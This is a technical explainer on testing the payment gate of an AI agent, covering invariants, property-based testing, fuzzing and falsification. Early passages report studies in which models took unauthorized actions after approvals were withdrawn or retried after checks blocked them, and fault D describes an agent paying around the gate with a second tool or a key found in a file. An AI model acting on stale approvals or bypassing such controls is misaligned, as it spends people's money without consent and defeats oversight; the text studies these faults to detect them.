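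Agents that retry also get more chances to hit a short gap. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of an unsafe write, 350 independent attempts would produce at least one with about 50% probability. Zheng and colleagues tested how four small open models react after a check blocks their action. The models retried in 48.2% of cases when the message contained only a notice that the record's version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, but in only 1.6% when it contained the failed condition and its current value.

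Approvals can become outdated in the same way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the product did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the content of an approved script.

Santos-Grueiro also gave five models tasks in which, partway through, someone withdrew an approval or changed a fact it relied on. The instructions allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized action.

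| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider refused some requests. The first column partly reflects the study's design, since agents could not see some changes without a signal. But even when the agent's tools could have revealed the change, every model acted without authorization in more than half of cases. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol most, because that model usually checked the status again after the change.

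A more careful model can't prevent an unauthorized action if approval is withdrawn after the model's last step. In tests with LangChain, a common framework for building agents, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals after the model had requested an action but before the framework carried it out. The framework didn't recheck the approvals, and 28 unauthorized writes went through. Adding a check at the time of each write stopped all of them.

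For fault C, the equivalent repair is to make the check and the send a single step that a halt can't interrupt, for example by having both the release and the halt acquire the same lock. This is harder when approvals and payments belong to separate services. In Santos-Grueiro's design for that case, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. If a person withdraws the approval, the action may remain possible until the permit expires.

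## Failures outside the stated property or the test environment

Running more tests eventually finds a rare fault, provided that the test fails when the fault occurs. The chance that one test detects a fault is a product of two factors:

p = P(the test triggers the fault) × P(the check fails once the fault is triggered)

Better generators and schedulers raise the first factor. If the second factor is zero, p is zero too, so the check never fails and even a billion clean runs give no evidence about the fault. The 3/N bound still holds, but it only limits how often the check fails.

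*Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with sets. A behaviour is an input together with the program's output, S is the set of correct behaviours, and A is the set that a property accepts. A valid property accepts every correct behaviour, so S is a subset of A. The property misses a fault if all the fault's wrong behaviours are also in A. For example, a broken sort function that returns 0, 1, 2, … for any list passes the check that its output is in ascending order. A function that reverses the list passes the check that the output has the same elements as the input. The two checks together reject both functions.

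### Missing, trivial and copied properties

None of the gate's three invariants covers who receives the money. If the gate sent an approved payment of 300 to the wrong account, the total could stay below 1,000, with no halt and no cancelled approval. The stateful test also compares each payment with the reference model's prediction, but this comparison catches the error only if the model tracks payees.

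A passing test suite gives no sign that a rule is missing. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had an AI model write tests for small Python functions from a list of rules. With the full list, the tests detected all 30 faulty functions. After the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests detected only 6, although every remaining test was correct.

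An invariant can also hold trivially. Suppose the test of invariant 1 read the gate's own total, and the gate stored it in a field that can't exceed 1,000. The check would pass even after payments of 5,000. Invariant 2 holds trivially in any test that never tries to release a payment after a halt. To detect this, a tester can count the attempts to release a payment after a halt that the gate would otherwise have allowed. If the count is zero, passing the check is no evidence that halts work.

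Li and colleagues' tool, PROBE, looks for weak properties automatically. One AI model writes a property, and another tries to write a wrong program that satisfies it. If the second model succeeds, the first revises the property to exclude that program. With the model Qwen3-80B, PROBE's tests detected 78.0% of mutants, compared with 68.2% when the model worked alone. Switching off the search for wrong programs lowered the score by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Weak properties can still be correct. All 20 tests in a sample written by the coding agent Claude Code were valid, but its tests detected only 70.8% of the mutants.

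Finally, a test can repeat a mistake in the code. If whoever wrote the reference model read the gate's code and concluded that 65,535 means "no amount set", the model would predict exactly the payment that fault A releases, and the comparison would pass. The separate check that payments total at most 1,000 would still fail, because it is based on the rule rather than the code. If that check also skipped payments with "no amount", the test could not detect fault A.

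### Simulated tools that behave better than the real ones

A test with a fake payment provider tests the gate and the fake together. Suppose the fake ignores a second payment with the same request number, but the real provider pays it again. Every retry test then passes, but a retry in real use pays twice. No sequence of commands can reveal this because the fake never pays a repeated request.

For a safety invariant, the fake provider should be able to do everything the real one can, including losing replies, delaying payments and paying twice. If it also does things the real one never does, this may cause false alarms but won't cause the tester to miss faults. To compare the two, a tester can send the same generated requests to the fake and to the provider's own test system, and look for any response from the test system that the fake could not have given. This comparison is also only a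 sample, and a provider's test system may behave better than its live one.

There is little evidence on how often fakes hide bugs. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) examined 110 runs in which AI-written tests missed a bug even though the agent had written down the requirement that the bug violated. An AI judge attributed 12 of the misses to flawed test logic, a category that includes race conditions and missing steps as well as replacing too much of the real system with fakes.

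### Fault D

In fault D, the agent has a second payment tool that reaches the provider without passing through the gate. Suppose the gate releases 900 and the agent then pays 500 with the second tool. The gate has stayed within its limit, but 1,400 has left the account, which breaks invariant 1.

The stateful test reads payments from the fake provider, so it would detect a payment from any source. But the test program contains only the gate and the fake, and it sends every command to the gate, so nothing in it can call the second tool. The test therefore cannot detect fault D, whatever sequence of commands, schedule or simulated crash it tries. The gate works correctly, and the invariants fail only for the larger system that includes it.

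A test can detect fault D if it can call all the agent's tools and monitors the account that funds all payments. If the agent has 20 tools and the generator picks one at random for each call, 59 calls have a 95% chance of including the second payment tool. The test fails at that tool's first payment because the reference model does not include it.

Listing every route to the provider is hard. An agent that can run shell commands might find the provider's key in a file and use it to pay, a route that no list of tools would include. The random tests of the monitor for medical and military agents missed three routes of this kind. Operators can reduce the problem by giving the provider's key only to the gate. They can also detect a bypass, though only after the money has left, by checking the provider's statement for payments that don't match a release in the gate's record.

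### Properties that no single run can refute

Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, distinguishes properties, which are true or false of one behaviour (an infinite sequence of states), from hyperproperties, which are true or false of a set of behaviours. Noninterference, the rule that secret data must not influence public output, is a hyperproperty.

*Hyperfuzzing* gives the example of a function that returns 1 if a secret number is above 2, and 0 otherwise. A run with the secret 7 returns 1. This doesn't prove a leak, because a function that always returns 1 would do the same without revealing the secret. A second run with the secret 1 returns 0, and the two runs prove the leak.

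*Hyperfuzzing* (2023) describes a way to test for such leaks called self-composition. A short wrapper takes one public input and two secrets, runs the function once with each secret, and fails if the results differ. Any ordinary testing tool can run the wrapper. If the secrets are random numbers from 0 to 9, 42% of tests expose the leak. If the function reacts to only one secret value out of 65,536, about one test in 33,000 exposes it. For the payment gate, the wrapper would run two copies of the gate with the same requests but different confidential notes, and compare everything the provider receives.

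The definition also determines which leaks count as violations. In the noninterference experiment described earlier, Hriţcu and colleagues compared only runs that both halted normally. Their corrected computer is designed to crash when a program tries to overwrite public data through a secret address. Whether it crashes can depend on the secret, so someone who sees the crash may learn something about the secret, but the tested property allows this leak.

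A program's random choices cause a different problem, because two runs can differ without any leak. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) gives a weaker property for such programs. For any two runs, there must be a third that has the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second. A finite number of test runs can't refute this, since the third run may not have been tried. Testers can instead give both runs the same random seed and schedule, which lets them compare the two directly again but can hide timing leaks. They can also run the program many times with each secret and compare how often each output occurs.

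"Every request is eventually decided" is a liveness property, which no finite run can refute, so testers usually add a deadline, such as 200 steps. They can also stop sending requests and injecting failures, then check that the gate clears its queue within a fixed time. A gate that always decides at step 201 fails the deadline test, although it meets the original requirement. A gate that stops deciding once 1,000 requests are waiting passes both tests if neither creates a queue that long.

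A finite run can sometimes settle the question if the tester knows more about the program. If the gate's complete state repeats while a request is waiting, no further input arrives, and the state alone determines what happens next, the gate will repeat the same steps forever.

### When one AI model writes the code and its tests

A model that misunderstands a requirement while writing the code may make the same mistake in the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models. They collected faulty solutions the models had written for programming tasks, then had the models write tests. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the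 same conversation as the faulty code.

Giving models the faulty code along with the description lowered fault detection by 13 percentage points on average. Once a model could see the code, the description made little difference, and asking the model to reason step by step or verify its tests didn't restore detection to the description-only level. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when asked to verify its work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Both sets executed over 97% of the lines. This suggests that the tests ran the faulty code but checked for the wrong results, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't measure that directly. All five models are small or old, and stronger ones may copy fewer mistakes.

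*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes one such copied mistake. A text comparison function used the wrong method in one case. The model treated the resulting behaviour as intended and wrote a test that required it.

Withholding the code removes this source of error, but the tester still needs to know what the code should do. Haeri and Ghelichi never showed their tester the code and varied what else it received:

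| What the tester received | Faulty functions detected, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Short description, with a request to plan the tests first | 2 |
| Short description, with a request to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| Short description, with a request for property-based tests | 28 |
| Full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| Full rules as a list, one test per rule | 30 |

The property-based tests did almost as well as the full list. However, 2 of the 15 sets rejected a correct program because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII, which the rules allowed.

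The researchers chose tasks whose short descriptions left out important cases, so the rules gave the tester information it would otherwise have had to guess. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models wrote no faulty programs, so there was nothing to detect. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that expected results based on a written specification improved fault detection, but people still had to check those results.

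### Two studies of tests based on specifications

Tufano and colleagues tested whether an AI agent writes better tests if it first writes down each function's contract, meaning what must be true before a call and what the function then guarantees. They used 90 past bugs from Google's production code and showed the agent only the repaired code. A bug counted as detected if the agent's tests all passed on the repaired code and at least one failed on the buggy version.

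In 275 of 450 runs, the contract contained the requirement that the bug had violated, and 151 of these runs (54.9%) produced tests that detected the bug. Only 34 of the other 175 runs (19.4%) did. The difference is large, but easy bugs may be both easier to specify and easier to detect. An invented example shows how much this could explain. Suppose half of the bugs are easy:

| | Requirement written down | Bug detected, whether or not it was written down |
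|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 90% of runs | 70% of runs |
| Hard bugs | 30% of runs | 10% of runs |

Then 55% of the runs with the requirement detect the bug, and 17.5% of the runs without it do. These figures are close to the real ones, even though writing down the requirement has no effect in the example. The real bugs did differ greatly in difficulty. An agent that wrote no contracts got the same result in every run for 59 of the 90 bugs, either always detecting the bug or always missing it.

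Comparing the two agents gives a better estimate of the effect. In a single run, the agent that wrote contracts detected 41.1% of the bugs and the other detected 36.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Within five runs, they detected 63.2% and 53.4%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035). If contracts help only when they contain the right requirement, which happened in 61% of runs, the single-run difference of 4.2 points corresponds to about 7 points in those runs, far below the 35 points in the first comparison.

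Two other features of the study limit what it shows about new code. An AI judge, which could see the repair, decided whether each contract contained the right requirement. The agent also inferred the contracts from code that was already correct. If the payment gate had been faulty, the agent might have written the fault into the contract.

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoided that risk by starting from the requirements. It compared two testing agents, both using Claude Opus 5, on 25 applications that AI agents had built from product requirements documents. One agent derived invariants from the document before opening the code, then used the code to find inputs that might break them. The other saw only the code. In a separate matched comparison, each agent had to fix its invariants in advance, one from the document alone and the other from the code alone. The researchers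 also ran the original two methods on PBT-Bench, the 365 planted bugs described earlier, and gave both agents the documentation.

| Comparison | Bugs found from the specification | Bugs found from the code | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, 25 applications | 126 | 113 | 70 |
| Matched comparison, same applications | 78 | 117 | 37 |
| PBT-Bench | 321 | 309 | 288 |

Starting from the specification didn't reliably find more bugs. The difference in the main comparison wasn't statistically significant, and in the matched comparison, starting from the code clearly worked better. When the researchers repeated the main experiment, the totals over three runs ranged from 115 to 131 for the specification-driven agent and from 118 to 131 for the other agent. The main comparison also gave the specification-driven agent more information and a different prompt.

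The kinds of bug the two agents found differed more consistently. In all three runs, problems with stored state or simultaneous operations made up 29% to 31% of the bugs found by the specification-driven agent, compared with 15% to 19% for the code-driven agent. Under the requirements for a photo-sharing application, for example, following a public account takes effect immediately. Only the specification-driven agent found that a request to follow a private account stayed pending after the account became public. The code-driven agent found more cases of badly handled input.

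Both agents could run the whole application, so they could also find missing checks like the one in fault D. The access control, identity and unsafe content category includes bugs where one part of an application skips a permission check made elsewhere. This category accounted for 6 of the 56 bugs that only the specification-driven agent found and 5 of the 43 that only the code-driven agent found.

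No complete list of the bugs in these applications exists, so an AI reviewer decided which failed tests revealed real ones. Two of the researchers checked 25 of its decisions and agreed that all involved genuine defects, though four might not matter in practice. Shukla and colleagues also found that the original PBT-Bench documentation sometimes states the tested properties and even the bugs, so the detection rates reported earlier for that benchmark may be too high. They rewrote the documentation for their own comparison.

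### Unclear requirements and independent checks

Writing a property can improve the requirement. For example, to test the payment gate's limit of 1,000, someone must decide whether a refund lowers the total. Li and colleagues reported 56 problems in widely used Python libraries. Developers confirmed 45 of them and, in five of those cases, changed the documentation instead of the code. Documentation can also mislead the tester. PROBE wrote one invalid property because a mathematical function's description used "less than" in a specialised sense.

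Differential testing runs two programs for the same task on the same inputs and looks for disagreements. It needs no expected results, but it can't determine which program is right. A chat application in Shukla and colleagues' study had two copies of the rule about who may remove a member, and the copies disagreed when both members had the same rank. Both testing agents found the disagreement. The requirements allowed the removal, but the code-driven agent proposed changing the copy that correctly allowed it.

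A second program is most useful if it makes different mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI-written programs. They used various agents, models and programming languages to produce 48 versions that passed an initial screening, then ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Other failures occurred because the specification didn't make clear which of two angles to measure.

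Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But one very poor version caused more than half of all the individual failures, so a typical version gained less from voting than the averages suggest.

For differential testing, it matters more that 27 of the 48 versions never failed. A tester who compared a faulty version with another chosen at random had a 57% chance of picking one of these 27, and the comparison would then have exposed every failure. Using another programming language did not guarantee different mistakes. Of the 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

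## Fuzzing guided by code coverage

A property-based test usually draws each input from scratch, while a coverage-guided fuzzer builds inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Fuzzing goes back to 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues fed random data to programs to see which would crash. Much later, a tool called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) made coverage guidance popular.

### The fuzzing loop

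For the payment gate, an input could be a string of bytes that encodes ten amounts and a list of commands. The fuzzer then works as follows:

1. The tester supplies one or more seed inputs, such as a list that submits, approves and releases one request. They form the initial corpus, the collection of inputs that the fuzzer builds on.
2. A compiler adds instrumentation to the gate, which is extra code that records the path of each run. AFL records edges, meaning jumps from one block of code to another, in a table.
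3. The fuzzer picks an input from the corpus and mutates it, for example by flipping bits, replacing a number, or copying one part of the input over another.
4. It runs the gate on the result. If the gate crashes, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it.
5. If the run took an edge that no earlier run had taken, or took a known edge noticeably more often, the fuzzer adds the input to the corpus. Otherwise it discards the input.
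6. It returns to step 3.

The choice in step 3 affects how quickly the fuzzer makes progress. *AFLFast*, a variant of AFL, spends more mutations on inputs that follow rarely taken paths. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) explains that these paths matter because vulnerabilities often lie in code that handles errors and boundary cases, which normal inputs seldom reach.

Coverage feedback can help a fuzzer find many more bugs. *Parser Knows Best* (2025) describes a fuzzer that generates database queries from a grammar. The fuzzer found 19 bugs with coverage feedback and 6 without. But feedback also makes each input depend on the results of earlier ones. Because the inputs aren't independent, the 3/N bound doesn't apply to a fuzzing run that finds no failures.

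### Turning an invariant into a crash

A basic fuzzer detects only crashes, and a gate that pays out 1,001 doesn't crash. The Made of Bugs blog post *Property-Based Testing Is Fuzzing* suggests adding an assertion that stops the program whenever the property is false. In the test of the gate, each "check" line would become such an assertion. The fuzzer can then find a payment above the limit the same way it finds a memory error.

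Testers can therefore use the same properties with either method, and several tools now combine them. Hypothesis has a function that turns a string of bytes into a test case and runs the test on it once, so an external fuzzer can supply the bytes. *Announcing HypoFuzz* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2021) introduced a fuzzer made for Hypothesis tests. HypoFuzz switches between the tests in a suite and prioritizes those where further fuzzing seems likely to make progress.

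*Coverage Guided, Property Based Testing* (Lampropoulos, Hicks and Pierce, 2019) measures how well coverage-guided fuzzing and property-based testing work together when a property has a demanding precondition. The paper's tool, FuzzChick, generates an initial input and then mutates it as structured data. Suppose the precondition is that a list must be sorted, and the generator produces 1, 3, 2, 4. An ordinary property-based test discards this list. FuzzChick might change the third number to 5, giving 1, 3, 5, 4. The list still isn't sorted, but the sorted part at its start is longer, so the code that checks the order runs for longer. FuzzChick counts this as new coverage and keeps the list. If mutation produces no new coverage for a long time, FuzzChick generates a fresh input.

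The FuzzChick evaluation tested noninterference on two simulated computers with planted faults, as Hriţcu and colleagues had done. It compared FuzzChick with QuickChick, which generates every input from scratch, and with an adaptation of Crowbar, an earlier tool in which AFL mutates the random bytes that the generator reads.

| Method | Simpler computer | More realistic computer |
|---|---|---|
| QuickChick and Crowbar | Mostly nothing within an hour | Most faults not found within eight hours |
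| FuzzChick | Most faults within seconds | A few minutes for most faults |

QuickChick found most faults in under a second when it used handwritten generators, but those generators took most of a person-year to develop and contained almost 1,000 lines of code. FuzzChick derived its generators and mutations automatically.

Crowbar's poor results suggest that coverage feedback isn't enough if the mutations are unsuitable. When a generator reads random bytes in order, changing an early byte can change everything generated after it. For the gate, mutating whole commands and amounts would be better than mutating the bytes used to generate them.

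### Why feedback helps with fault A

Suppose the code compares a four-byte number in the input with one particular value. If the fuzzer can detect only a complete match, finding it takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) random tries on average. If the fuzzer can detect each correct byte, it can keep an input whose first byte is right and work on the second. Each byte then takes about 2⁸ = 256 tries, so all four take about 1,024.

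The table gives the average number of tries for several comparisons, assuming that the fuzzer changes only the bytes that matter.

| What the code compares | Only a complete match is visible | Each matched byte is visible |
|---|---|---|
| A two-byte amount with 65,535 | 65,536 | 512 |
| A four-byte amount with 65,535 | 4.3 billion | 1,024 |
| A 16-byte payment reference with a secret number | 3 × 10³⁸ | 4,096 |
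| The hash of a 16-byte reference with a stored hash | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10³⁸ |

Feedback makes no difference in the last row because changing any byte of the reference changes the whole hash. An input whose hash matches the first byte of the stored hash loses that match at the next mutation. A fuzzer is therefore no more likely than a random generator to find the secret condition described earlier, which a dishonest programmer hides behind a hash.

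Plain branch coverage doesn't show partial matches. In the test "is the amount 65,535?", an amount with one correct byte takes the same branch as any other wrong amount. A fuzzer can detect partial matches if the code compares the bytes one at a time, or if the fuzzer also records the values being compared, as LibFuzzer can. AFL can also find this fault by inserting common boundary values, including 65,535, into its inputs.

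Coverage feedback also helps in a full test of the gate. Random tests expose fault A at most once in 930,000 tests, because the request must also be submitted, approved and released. About 7% of random command lists take some request through those steps. The fuzzer keeps the first list that does, because it reaches the code that releases payments for the first time. After that, only the amount needs to change. If the input has 40 bytes and each mutation replaces one random byte, matching the two bytes of the amount one after the other takes about 20,000 tries (2 × 40 × 256).

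### Why branch coverage gives no signal for fault B

Suppose the gate stores the last two commands and uses them with the current one to look up the request's new status in a table. Fault B is one wrong entry in this table. After the same request is approved, cancelled and resubmitted, the entry gives "approved" instead of "waiting for consent".

The faulty sequence takes no new branch, because the same line of code does every lookup and ordinary payments have already taken the branch that releases approved requests. A sequence that stops after approve and cancel takes no new branch either, so the fuzzer does not keep it. The fuzzer therefore has to produce all three commands by chance, which is about as unlikely as with a random generator (1 in 12,500 per starting position). Qian and Fang (2022), in *Investigating Coverage Guided Fuzzing with Mutation Testing*, make the general point that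 triggering a bug can require an interesting program state as well as the right path.

Coverage would help more in a system with 32-bit request numbers, where random commands almost never refer to the same request. Approving a request that exists takes a different branch from approving one that doesn't. When a mutation copies a request number from one command to another, the fuzzer detects the new branch and keeps the mutated input.

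A tester can also give the fuzzer a different signal. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (Keles, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes some tools that maximise the number of instructions executed, to find inputs that slow a program down, and others that maximise the variety of plans a database makes for its queries. For the gate, the signal could be the last two operations and whether they named the same request, which makes 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 combinations. Once the fuzzer has a sequence ending in each combination, it could pick one at random and add a random command. Each try would then find fault B with probability 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500, five times as likely as before.

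A more detailed signal would be worse. If the tester reported the exact last two commands, the fuzzer would keep 2,500 sequences, of which only ten are useful, and the probability would fall back to 1 in 12,500. The signal has to identify a few states worth building on, so the tester again needs some idea of where a fault might be.

None of these signals helps find faults C and D as long as the test sends commands to the gate one at a time and can't call the second payment tool.

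### Solving for an input

Symbolic execution calculates an input that takes a particular branch. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of input values and collects the conditions that each branch imposes on them. In fault A, let a be the amount. An ordinary payment of 300 takes the branch for a ≠ 65,535. The tool reverses this condition and combines it with the conditions for reaching that point. A program called a constraint solver then looks for values that satisfy all of them. It immediately returns a = 65,535, and running the gate with that amount exposes the fault.

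Microsoft used this method in a tool called SAGE, which tested the parts of Windows that read files. SAGE found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing discovered during the development of Windows 7. It typically ran last, so other tools had already missed those bugs.

Symbolic execution can also find fault B. An assertion is a branch with a failing side, so the tool can use the solver to look for commands that make invariant 3 fail. The number of paths makes this difficult. Four commands allow 5⁴ = 625 sequences of operations, and twenty allow about 95 trillion, even before counting the choice of request in each command.

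Other limits come from the code itself:

- **Loops:** each further pass through a loop creates another path, so tools often stop after a fixed number. They can then miss a fault that appears only with the thousandth pending request.
- **Hashes:** the solver can't reverse a hash, so it can't satisfy a condition on one.
- **Outside calls:** the payment provider's code isn't available to the tool. It can explore what follows from one recorded reply, or the tester can write a substitute for the provider, which may be wrong.

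Many tools combine the two methods by fuzzing and calling the solver only when the fuzzer can't get past a branch.

### Two smart-contract bugs

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money, so their invariants are often similar to those of the payment gate. In 2024, Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* described how the security firm used Echidna, a fuzzer that generates sequences of transactions, to reproduce two bugs well known from formal verification.

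The first bug was in MakerDAO, the system behind the digital currency DAI. The total debt recorded in the system should always equal the total amount of DAI. Four years after the code went live, a prover made by Certora showed that this invariant could fail. Calling the function "fold" and then "init" changed the debt but not the amount of DAI. Echidna broke the invariant in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop.

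The second bug was in Compound, a lending system. Compound used a 16-bit number to record which assets a user had deposited, but checked them with an 8-bit mask. It therefore ignored some deposits and could seize the collateral of a user who had deposited enough. Echidna found a violation within minutes.

In both cases, Trail of Bits already knew which invariant would fail. For Compound, the testers also limited the number of users and added a function that calculated the total collateral independently. The running time doesn't include the work of finding the right invariant. Trail of Bits, which sells that work as a service, says that "writing good invariants is 80% of the work".

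The comparison shows that a fuzzer can quickly find some bugs that became known through a prover. It covers only two bugs, chosen because they were famous, so it can't show how many others a fuzzer would miss.

### The cost of finding the next bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how many more bugs a fuzzer finds with more machines. They ran AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU years in total. Twenty-five of the programs came from a standard test suite in which each program contains at least one known vulnerability. They ran LibFuzzer on each of these 25 programs twenty times, for six hours each time.

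The researchers simulated the additional machines by rescaling time, so that an event after one hour on one machine counted as an event after half an hour on two. This assumes all machines share their discoveries instantly. In a preliminary test without such sharing, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers covered only slightly more code than 32 fuzzers without feedback, so real fuzzing probably needs more machines than the simulation did.

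Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities. A straight line fitted to the results for the 25 programs explained over 97% of the variation. So if 100 times as many machines find five more bugs in a month, finding another five would take 10,000 times the original number. Adding machines helped much more with finding the same bugs again, where 512 machines reduced the time needed from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute.

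A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose a program has one fault that each test triggers with probability 1/2, one with 1/4, one with 1/8, and so on. After n tests, a fault with probability p remains undiscovered with probability of about e^(−pn). Doubling the number of tests therefore finds, on average,

Σ (e^(−pn) − e^(−2pn))

additional faults. Each fault is half as likely as the one before it, so its second term cancels the first term of the one before. The sum is almost exactly 1 once n is more than a few tests. Doubling the tests always finds about one more fault, however many tests have already run.

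The law depends on there being many faults with widely varying probabilities. If only one rare fault remains, doubling the tests nearly doubles the chance of finding it. A small payment gate may have only a few faults, so the law can't predict how many more a longer run would find.

Later results agree only partly with the law. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that distributing work better made parallel fuzzing speed up by a factor greater than the number of machines, and suggests that this may call the law into question. In *DynamiQ*, Yan, Murray and colleagues (2025) ran a different fuzzer on 18 programs with five, ten and fifteen physical processor cores. Compared with five cores, ten covered 3.4% more branches and fifteen covered 6.7% more. If each doubling added the same amount, fifteen cores would have added 5.4%. Returns therefore fell more slowly than the law predicts, but tripling the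 hardware still added little coverage. The experiment tested a narrow range of core counts, and this comparison measured branches, not bugs.

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software, usually once a day. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. Under the law, this share should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the session number, to about 1.4% by the 26th session and below 0.1% by the 1,000th. It was actually 4.9% at the 26th session and stayed around 2.2% after that.

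This doesn't refute the law, because the law describes a fixed program and developers kept changing these programs. An earlier study that Shirai and colleagues cite traced 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing to recent code changes. Operators should therefore fuzz the gate again after every change, however long the previous version ran without a failure.

Years of fuzzing also provide no evidence about code the fuzzer never reaches. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. Only two fuzzers were active on it, and they covered about 19% of the code. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the same limit for an authorisation engine. Random tests found 21 bugs in the engine but could not find any outside the scope of their generators.

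AI models that look for bugs don't have to follow the same law, since they can read the code and choose what to try. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), a model called Sol found about 115 different bugs in 12 parts of Windows, including 43 in the last third of its budget, so its discovery rate had not yet started to fall.

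## Adversarial search for violations

Adversarial search looks for inputs that make the gate break a rule, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code, even if it brings the gate no closer to a violation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals: finding a violation, finding the most likely violation, and estimating how often violations happen. The first, called falsification, requires only that the tester can run the system and recognise a violation. The other two also require knowing how likely each input is in real use.

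### A score for the spending limit

Falsification usually replaces a yes-or-no rule with a score that is positive while the rule holds and negative once a run has broken it. The search then tries to make the score as low as possible. For invariant 1, a natural score is

score = 1,000 − total paid

Suppose the gate had a small extra fault and allowed totals up to 1,001. A run that pays 300 and 350 scores 350. The search changes one amount at random and keeps the change if the score falls. Raising the second payment to 600 lowers the score to 100. If the search tries 800 instead, the gate refuses the payment, so the total drops to 300 and the search discards the change. Smaller increases bring the total to 1,000, and one more unit gives a score of −1, which is a violation.

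Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a similar rule for a simulated car, whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search chooses ten numbers, which set the throttle at seven fixed times and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three throttle times and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2, which breaks the rule.

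Random inputs never violated the car's requirement in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. By the 3/N rule, those 15,000 simulations limit the failure rate to 0.02%, but only for drivers who move the pedals at random. A driver who holds the throttle down violates the requirement every time. The best conventional tool, which builds a simplified model of the car from earlier simulations, needed an average of 4.8 simulations to find a violation.

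### Why the score doesn't lead to fault A

The same score works badly for fault A. The table shows what happens when a test submits, approves and releases a single request.

| Amount | Gate's response | Total paid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | pays | 300 | 700 |
| 999 | pays | 999 | 1 |
| 1,000 | pays | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,001 to 65,534 | refuses | 0 | 1,000 |
| 65,535 | pays | 65,535 | −64,535 |

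The score falls as the amount rises to 1,000 and then jumps to its maximum. A search that follows the score will therefore concentrate on amounts just below 1,000. If it lands on a larger amount, the neighbouring amounts all score the same, so comparing scores doesn't help it find 65,535. It can be less likely to find the fault than a generator that draws amounts uniformly.

A numerical search suits fault C much better if the tester can set precisely when the halt occurs and the timing repeats exactly. If the halt comes too early, the gate refuses the payment, and if it comes too late, the payment has already left. The tester can therefore keep trying the midpoint between the latest halt that came too early and the earliest that came too late. With a gap of 10 microseconds in a one-second test, this finds the violation within 17 runs, compared with about 300,000 for halts at random moments.

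Fault B gives no such guidance, because the gate either uses a cancelled approval or doesn't. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had the same problem with rules about the car's gear, which can only be a whole number. The score stayed at fixed levels, such as 0.5, while the inputs changed.

Their own tool asks a language model for the next input, and the model can use the meaning of the rule as well as the score. When the small model GPT-5-nano was given only numbered inputs and scores, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed rule and failed in one of ten runs. When the prompt named the throttle and brake and stated the rule, the model succeeded in every run and needed 1.4 simulations on average. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, broke the rule on its first attempt in all ten runs.

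### Learning which sequences lead to failure

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the system's surroundings and tries to cause the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the program three kinds of reward:

- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose;
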